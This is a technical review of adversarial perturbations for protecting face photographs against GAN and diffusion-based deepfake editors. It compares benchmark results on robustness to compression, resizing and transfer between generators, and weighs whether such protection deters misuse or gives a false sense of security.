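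PGD adds a lot of computation to each round of training. *Improving the Speed and Quality of GAN by Adversarial Training* (Zhong, Liu and Hsieh, 2020) reduces this computation with a method called FastGAN. One backward pass gives both the gradient for the discriminator's weights and the gradient for the real images. FastGAN uses the weight gradient to update the discriminator and the signs of the image gradient to update the perturbation, which it carries over to the next step. The perturbation limit is 0.006 for CIFAR-10, less than one step between pixel values in the image file, and 0.03 for the ImageNet subset, just under four steps. The table compares image quality by FID, where lower is better.

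| Method | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, ImageNet subset at 128 × 128 | Training hours, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | 14.59 | 30.83 | 164 |
| Rob-GAN | 20.75 | 33.98 | 50 |
| FastGAN | 12.97 | 14.48 | 20 |
| FastGAN with Rob-GAN's loss | 20.90 | 25.38 | 20 |
| FastGAN without perturbations | 13.93 | not reported | not reported |

FastGAN was the best of the three methods and the fastest to train, but the perturbations account for only part of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, removing them raised FID by about 1, while going back to Rob-GAN's loss raised it by about 8. Even without perturbations, FastGAN scored better than SNGAN.

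Both studies measured the quality of pictures that the finished generator made from random codes and class labels, but neither attacked the generator. A GAN can therefore be described as using "adversarial training" without any evidence that it resists an attack on its input.

More recent work steadies the discriminator with random noise. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) trains a discriminator with billions of parameters, which is prone to collapse. An established remedy, R1 regularisation, penalises the squared length of the discriminator's gradient on real images, but it requires a costly second round of differentiation. The paper instead penalises

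(D(x) − D(x + n))²

where n is Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation σ. To a first approximation, D changes by g · n, where g is its gradient, and the average of (g · n)² is σ²‖g‖². The cheap penalty therefore has nearly the same effect as R1, apart from the factor σ². Random noise works here because the penalty targets any change in the score, and over many draws the noise covers every direction. It never looks for the most harmful direction, though, so a discriminator that will serve as a detector still needs an FGSM or PGD test of its own.

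## Testing after compression and on other generators

In most of the tests so far, the tester had the generator's weights and fed it the exact pixel values the attack had computed. Someone who posts a protected portrait can't count on either condition, because the website compresses the file and a stranger chooses which generator edits it. The best evidence on how much of the attack's effect survives these changes comes from research on protecting photographs against deepfakes. That research uses PGD and other iterated descendants of FGSM, so its figures can't be assumed to hold for FGSM's single step, which has to be tested separately. *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a budget for FGSM among its settings but reports no FGSM results. An iterated perturbation fits one model's gradient more closely than a single step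 does, so it may also lose more of its effect when the file or the model changes.

### Eight generators and seven methods

Baek and colleagues made the widest comparison, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They protected face photographs from CelebA-HQ and gave them to eight generators. StarGAN, StyleCLIP and DiffAE edit attributes such as hair or age. The other five swap faces, putting the identity from the protected photograph on a person in another photograph. DiffAE, DiffSwap and DiffFace are diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise over many steps.

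Five of the seven protection methods use a gradient computed on the model they target. One is plain PGD. "Disrupting" is the attack by Ruiz and colleagues with a blur inside the loop, and DF-RAP replaces the blur with an approximation of JPEG compression. Anti-Forgery changes only the colour channels, and the latent attack by Kos and colleagues changes the code the encoder produces. The other two, SCOL and NullSwap, each train a network to alter photographs so that a face swapper can't pick up the person's identity, and neither needs access to the target generator.

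The table gives the mean squared error between the clean and disrupted outputs, on the −1-to-1 scale, when the gradient methods had full access to the generator.

| Generator | PGD | Disrupting | DF-RAP | Anti-Forgery | Latent | SCOL | NullSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 1.372 | 0.300 | 0.269 | 1.618 | 0.096 | 0.059 | 0.005 |
| StyleCLIP | 5.409 | 0.331 | 0.392 | 0.805 | 0.212 | 0.048 | 0.011 |
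| DiffAE (diffusion) | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.062 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| SimSwap | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| pSp-mix | 0.543 | 0.127 | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| BlendFace | 0.059 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| DiffSwap (diffusion) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| DiffFace (diffusion) | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

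Of the methods tested, Anti-Forgery did the most damage to StarGAN and the least to DiffAE, so testing on one generator can produce a ranking that doesn't hold for others. The results varied much less between sets of photographs. With StarGAN, PGD's error was 1.28 and 1.29 on two other collections of faces.

The StyleCLIP figure for PGD needs correcting. It is above 4, the largest squared error two images on this scale can have, so some of StyleCLIP's raw outputs must have fallen outside the valid pixel range. Saving the images would clip those values and remove part of the error, so testers should clip the outputs before measuring them.

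### What compression removes

To measure how well a protection survives an edit T, such as compression, Baek and colleagues divide the damage after the edit by the damage without it:

robustness = L(r, G(T(x + η))) / L(r, G(x + η))

They cap this ratio at 1 and average it over eight edits and four measures. The edits are blur, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise (which turns scattered pixels black or white), each at two strengths. The measures are squared error, LPIPS, an identity score and BRISQUE, which rates an image's quality without a reference (higher is worse). The table shows the squared error on StarGAN for the harshest of these edits, beside the average score.

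| Method | No edit | Stronger blur | JPEG, quality 90 | JPEG, quality 70 | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.372 | 0.056 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.70 |
| Disrupting | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.85 |
| DF-RAP | 0.269 | 0.019 | 0.334 | 0.114 | 0.80 |
| Anti-Forgery | 1.618 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.63 |
| Latent | 0.096 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.73 |
| SCOL | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.99 |
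| NullSwap | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.98 |

JPEG at quality 70 removed 99.8% of PGD's squared error, yet PGD's robustness score is still 0.70 because the score is an average and several of the edits barely change the image. The weaker blur left PGD's error on StarGAN unchanged to four decimals, which a real blur of that size would be unlikely to do. The Gaussian noise had standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.003, less than half the gap between adjacent 8-bit pixel values on the −1-to-1 scale.

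BRISQUE inflates the robustness score further. StarGAN's output had a BRISQUE of 36.5 under PGD and 17.4 after quality-70 compression had removed nearly all the pixel damage, so this part of the ratio was still 0.48. On DiffSwap, BRISQUE lowers the robustness score. PGD's robustness is 0.44 there, although the pixel error and LPIPS didn't change at all, because BRISQUE can be negative and went from 4.0 without an edit to about −5 with one. The damage after each realistic edit is more informative than any such average.

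SCOL's changes to the photographs were too large for compression to remove, which explains its near-perfect robustness, but they were also large enough for a viewer to notice. The squared error between the original and altered photographs was 0.062, a typical change of about 32 file steps, compared with about 5 for PGD. StarGAN's outputs then differed by 0.059, no more than the photographs did.

The effect of compression also depends on the generator. JPEG compression at quality 70 left 35% of PGD's squared error on pSp-mix and 4% on StyleCLIP, where the remaining error was still 0.22.

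A tester should also apply each edit to the clean photograph, because the edit alone can change the generator's output. NullSwap's error on StarGAN rose from 0.005 to 0.053 after light salt-and-pepper noise, and the noise itself must account for most of the increase. Comparing G(T(x + η)) with G(T(x)) isolates the perturbation's effect.

None of this makes compression a safe defence for a generator, since an attacker can put it inside the attack, as DF-RAP does.

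### Averaging the loss over random edits

Expectation over transformation, the averaging that Ruiz and colleagues tried against blur, works for any set of edits. The attack maximises the average loss over edits t drawn at random:

maximise E[ L(G(t(x + η)), G(x)) ], with |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

At each step, the attack samples a few edits and applies each to a copy of the current image. It runs the edited copies through the generator, averages the gradients and takes the usual signed step. A pattern that works only on the unedited image contributes little to the average, so the attack moves towards patterns that several edits leave intact.

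The result depends on how often the attack draws each edit. Suppose perturbation A does damage of 1.0 on an untouched file and 0.02 after compression, while perturbation B does 0.4 and 0.3. If half the draws are untouched and half are compressed, A has the higher average damage, 0.51 against 0.35. If three-quarters are compressed, B has the higher average, 0.325 against 0.265.

Yao and colleagues studied this choice on SimSwap, using 30 edits in six groups: noise, colour changes, blur, stylisation (such as brightness or contrast), compression and geometric changes. For each edit, they made perturbations using that edit alone, with 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.05, then tested them under all 30 edits on 1,000 pairs of faces. They measured identity similarity, the cosine between the swapped face and the person whose face SimSwap was supposed to copy, so a lower value means better protection.

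Without protection, the similarity was about 0.52. Perturbations trained on noise lowered it to between 0.27 and 0.32 when the test edit was also noise, but under blur the similarity was 0.52 to 0.53, so the protection was gone. Perturbations trained on box blur did better, with similarities of 0.24 to 0.38 across blur, noise and colour changes. Training on hue shifts was nearly useless, with an average similarity of 0.47.

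Perturbations trained on other edits also held up poorly under JPEG compression, with most similarities above 0.5. Turning the photograph upside down gave a similarity of only 0.07, but that edit ruins the swap even without a perturbation, so each edit needs its own unprotected baseline.

Because the edits differ so much, Yao and colleagues let a neural network choose them. The network takes a photograph and assigns a probability to every combination of edit and strength. During training, the method samples several sets of edits, makes a one-step perturbation from each, and measures the damage under a list of validation edits. It then raises the probability of choices that do better than average, with a cap to keep any single combination from dominating. The trained network favoured Gaussian blur and uniform noise, and almost never chose hue shifts.

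The final perturbations took 150 steps of PGD. The table gives the identity similarity on photographs that the network hadn't trained on.

| Method | No edit | Noise | Blur | Compression | All 30 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.534 | 0.495 | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.482 |
| PGD | 0.192 | 0.355 | 0.521 | 0.366 | 0.360 |
| DF-RAP | 0.284 | 0.387 | 0.489 | 0.359 | 0.375 |
| Averaging, all edits equally likely | 0.304 | 0.359 | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
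| Averaging, learned choice | 0.181 | 0.258 | 0.234 | 0.236 | 0.238 |

The learned choice of edits lowered the overall similarity by 26% compared with drawing all edits equally often. It even beat plain PGD on untouched files. This can happen because the attack maximises the distance between images while the test measures identity, so the best perturbation for one may not be the best for the other.

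Knowing the edits in advance helps a great deal. In a harder test, the perturbations were trained on blur and stylisation, then tested on colour changes and compression. Equal averaging scored 0.364, worse than the 0.335 of plain PGD, which doesn't prepare for any edits. The learned choice scored 0.280, but it had an advantage because its network also learned from validation edits that equal averaging never used.

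### Shrinking and compressing a portrait

A photograph is usually altered more than once before it reaches a stranger. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, tested JPEG compression at quality 75, shrinking to half the width and height, and both in sequence on 100 CelebA-HQ portraits. They used StarGAN to edit photographs protected by two iterated methods, DF-RAP and Anti-Forgery, and diffusion models for two others, FaceShield and FaceLock. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between the edits of the protected and the clean photographs, where a higher value means weaker protection.

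| Method | No change | JPEG | Shrinking | JPEG, then shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-RAP | 0.513 | 0.676 | 0.853 | 0.881 |
| Anti-Forgery | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| FaceShield | 0.871 | 0.894 | 0.872 | 0.884 |
| FaceLock | 0.520 | 0.519 | 0.625 | 0.602 |

DF-RAP withstood compression better than shrinking, which its design doesn't cover. Its average PSNR rose from 12.9 dB to 25.6 dB after shrinking alone, roughly a nineteenfold fall in squared error. Sun and colleagues mostly emphasize the sequence of edits, but among these four methods, only DF-RAP lost more protection under the sequence than under either edit alone, and only slightly. There is more consistent evidence that the sequence does more harm in their other experiment, which protected portraits against a model that turns them into talking videos. By SSIM, all four protections tested there lost more under the sequence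 than under either edit, though shrinking alone did most of the harm. For Silencer-I, one of the four, SSIM rose from 0.469 without edits to 0.605 after JPEG, 0.670 after shrinking and 0.697 after both.

The protection may be weaker than these scores indicate, because shrinking and compressing a clean portrait also changes StarGAN's output a little, and the study doesn't report an SSIM for that case. The scores for DF-RAP and Anti-Forgery were far apart at first but ended at 0.88 and 0.89, so both may have reached the score of an unprotected portrait.

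For DF-RAP on StarGAN without edits, Baek and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.48 in the ICML benchmark, close to the second study's 0.51. For Anti-Forgery, however, they report 0.12, while the second study reports 0.84. The second study may have saved the protected photographs as files before editing them, which could explain the difference, since even JPEG at quality 90 wiped out Anti-Forgery's effect in the benchmark. The budgets or settings may also have differed. In any case, a tester should save the perturbed image and load it again before running the generator.

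Sun and colleagues deliberately remove the protection in about 1.3 seconds per image, with no training. They compress and shrink the portrait, restore the face with GFPGAN and the background with ESRGAN, and mix a fifth of the protected image back into the face to keep its detail. When they did this to portraits protected with DF-RAP, StarGAN's edits reached an SSIM of 0.876. This is about the same as after shrinking and compression alone, but the portrait is back at full size.

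### Moving to another generator

For transfer, Baek and colleagues make a perturbation on a source generator, feed the photograph to a different target generator, and compare the damage with what an attack on the target itself achieves:

transfer efficiency = (damage from the source's perturbation) / (damage from the target's own perturbation)

They measure both on the target, cap the ratio at 1 and average it over measures. The squared errors indicate that much less of the damage transfers than PGD's score of 0.44 in the StarGAN results would suggest. The squared errors in the last column below are calculated from differences that Baek and colleagues publish in another comparison.

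| Target | PGD made on the target | PGD made on SimSwap |
|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 1.3715 | 0.0515 |
| StyleCLIP | 5.4086 | 0.0061 |
| pSp-mix | 0.5427 | 0.0035 |
| BlendFace | 0.0591 | 0.0001 |

On StarGAN, the transferred perturbation did less than 4% of the damage, and on the other three less than 1%. BRISQUE inflates the transfer score, as it did the robustness score, because an undamaged picture still has a BRISQUE value. The ratio also favors weak attacks, since if two perturbations do the same damage after transfer, the one that was weaker on the target gets the higher score.

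Some perturbations do transfer to other generators. *Restricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Against DeepFake Face Swapping* (2022) creates them using a substitute model that reconstructs faces, without access to the target model. The published examples show strong distortion in the outputs of StarGAN and AttGAN, and one perturbed photograph spoiled edits to several attributes. Because these examples show the same photograph under different edits, they do not support the paper's conclusion that the perturbation would work on any face.

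An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to rely on transfer. Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Protecting Against Image Translation Deepfakes by Leaking Universal Perturbations*, adapted query-based attacks on classifiers to face editors and found that they took too many queries to be practical. They cut the number of queries by 30% on GANimation and StarGAN by attacking a small set of images first, then reusing what worked to attack new ones. The method still requires knowing which editor to query, which the owner of a portrait seldom knows.

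### Why diffusion models look tougher

PGD's squared error was 1.37 on StarGAN and 0.0046 on DiffSwap, a factor of about 300. Diffusion alone can't explain most of that gap, because the two models do different jobs. StarGAN redraws the protected photograph, so the attack can spoil the whole picture, whereas a face swapper takes most of its picture from another photograph that isn't attacked. SimSwap and BlendFace, which also swap faces but aren't diffusion models, had errors of 0.044 and 0.059, about ten times DiffSwap's. The errors on StarGAN and DiffAE, which both edit attributes, differ by a factor of about 12.

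DiffSwap's figure may not reflect the attack at all. It stayed at 0.0046 under all eight edits, and almost every other method produced nearly the same value. A second run on the clean photograph would show how much the output varies without an attack.

Baek and colleagues think that repeated denoising gradually removes the perturbation. To test this, they ran DiffAE with different numbers of sampling steps and measured PGD's effect.

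| Sampling steps | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| LPIPS | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.323 | 0.302 | 0.279 |

The error fell by 84%, as their explanation predicts, with most of the fall between 10 and 20 steps. But they don't say whether they recomputed the perturbation for each number of steps. If they computed it once, for ten steps, the error fell partly because the perturbation didn't transfer well to other settings. If they recomputed it, PGD required gradients through up to 200 rounds of denoising, which may make the perturbation harder to optimise. Their main result for DiffAE, 0.119, matches the ten-step setting, where the model is easiest to disrupt.

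Diffusion models can be vulnerable to other attacks. A face swapper has to extract the person's identity from the source photograph, and an attack can target that step. On DiffFace, the latent attack and NullSwap changed the identity far more than PGD did, although their pixel errors were still small.

### When pixels and identity disagree

An ordinary identity distance can mislead because the generator changes the face even without an attack. Baek and colleagues therefore propose a calibrated identity ratio:

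calibrated identity ratio = 1 − d(x, G(x)) / d(x, G(x + η))

Here d is the identity distance computed with a face-recognition network, and negative ratios are set to zero. If the normal edit changes the identity by 0.3 and the disrupted edit changes it by 0.5, the ratio is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. If the attack adds no identity change, the ratio is zero, even if the generator preserves faces poorly.

On DiffAE, the latent attack had the highest LPIPS distance (0.460) and the highest ordinary identity distance between the clean and disrupted outputs (0.506), but its calibrated ratio was only 0.012. Baek and colleagues found that it had mostly damaged the background and left the face recognisable. NullSwap had a squared error of only 0.005 and an LPIPS distance of 0.035 but a calibrated ratio of 0.503, so a tester who looked only at pixels would have dismissed it.

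The ratio is also limited because it compares the output with the original photograph, so it counts identity changes that the protected photograph already contains. NullSwap's perturbation changes the photograph by a squared error of 0.0036, not much less than the 0.0053 by which DiffAE's output moved, so DiffAE may have done little more than reproduce an already altered face. Measuring the identity distance between the original and protected photographs would show whether it did.

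Ratios from different generators aren't comparable. Unrelated faces have an identity distance of about 1, so an attack on a generator whose normal output already has a distance of 0.6 can reach a ratio of only about 0.4.

### One perturbation for several models

Someone who doesn't know which editor a stranger will use can attack several at once. An ensemble attack adds up the losses of all the models before each step:

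maximise L(G₁(x + η), r₁) + L(G₂(x + η), r₂) + …, with |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

When Yeh and colleagues used one perturbation against an ensemble of their four CycleGANs, the nullifying attack worked on all four, but the distorting attack became weaker. This shows that one perturbation can work against several known models, but it doesn't show that the perturbation would transfer to other models, because every model they tested was in the ensemble.

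CMUA, the method by Huang and colleagues, also uses a single perturbation for all photographs. It combines attacks on many faces and several models into one pattern, which the owner can then add to any new portrait without running a generator. However, the same pattern has to suit every face, and anyone who obtains a single portrait both with and without protection can subtract one version from the other and recover most of the pattern.

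Baek and colleagues built a CMUA perturbation on DiffAE and SimSwap and compared it with PGD perturbations made on either model alone. CMUA's squared error was 82% lower than PGD's on DiffAE (0.021 against 0.119) and 74% lower on SimSwap, though they describe the loss on these source models as slight. On the unseen StarGAN, CMUA's error was higher, at 0.056 compared with about 0.05 for the single-model perturbations. On BlendFace, it was 0.0002.

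LEAT, an ensemble version of the latent attack, lost much less on its source models, 2% on DiffAE and 7% on SimSwap. Its benefit on unseen models is hard to judge because seven of the eight values the benchmark reports for LEAT on those models match CMUA's to four decimals, so one set may be a copying error. That would also affect the transferred PGD errors given earlier, which depend on CMUA's values. As printed, the figures support using an ensemble to protect against editors the owner can name, but give little reason to expect protection against others.

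### A deterrent or a false sense of security

Protection can work against a known editor. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense* reports that its perturbations stopped every attempt at attribute editing, with a PSNR above 40 dB between the original and protected photographs. Plenty of misuse needs no expertise, and a person who downloads a public editor and gets a ruined face may give up. Yao and colleagues also show that careful training can keep much of the effect through edits the owner has anticipated.

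Baek et al. and Sun et al. warn that protection can give people a false sense of security. Once a portrait is online, other people can try different edits and editors for as long as they like, including editors that didn't exist when the owner posted it. *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* acknowledges that the perturbation is useless if a clean copy is available anywhere. It also notes that most deepfake systems are closed cloud services, whose gradients the owner can't compute.

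The warning is the better supported of the two positions, mainly because the protection can fail without anyone trying to defeat it. A screenshot or an automatic resize may be enough, so a perturbation that doesn't survive an ordinary upload won't deter even a careless user. One that does survive might still be worth adding, provided that the owner posts only pictures they would be willing to post unprotected. The claim of deterrence depends on people giving up when they get a spoiled picture, and none of these experiments measured whether they do.
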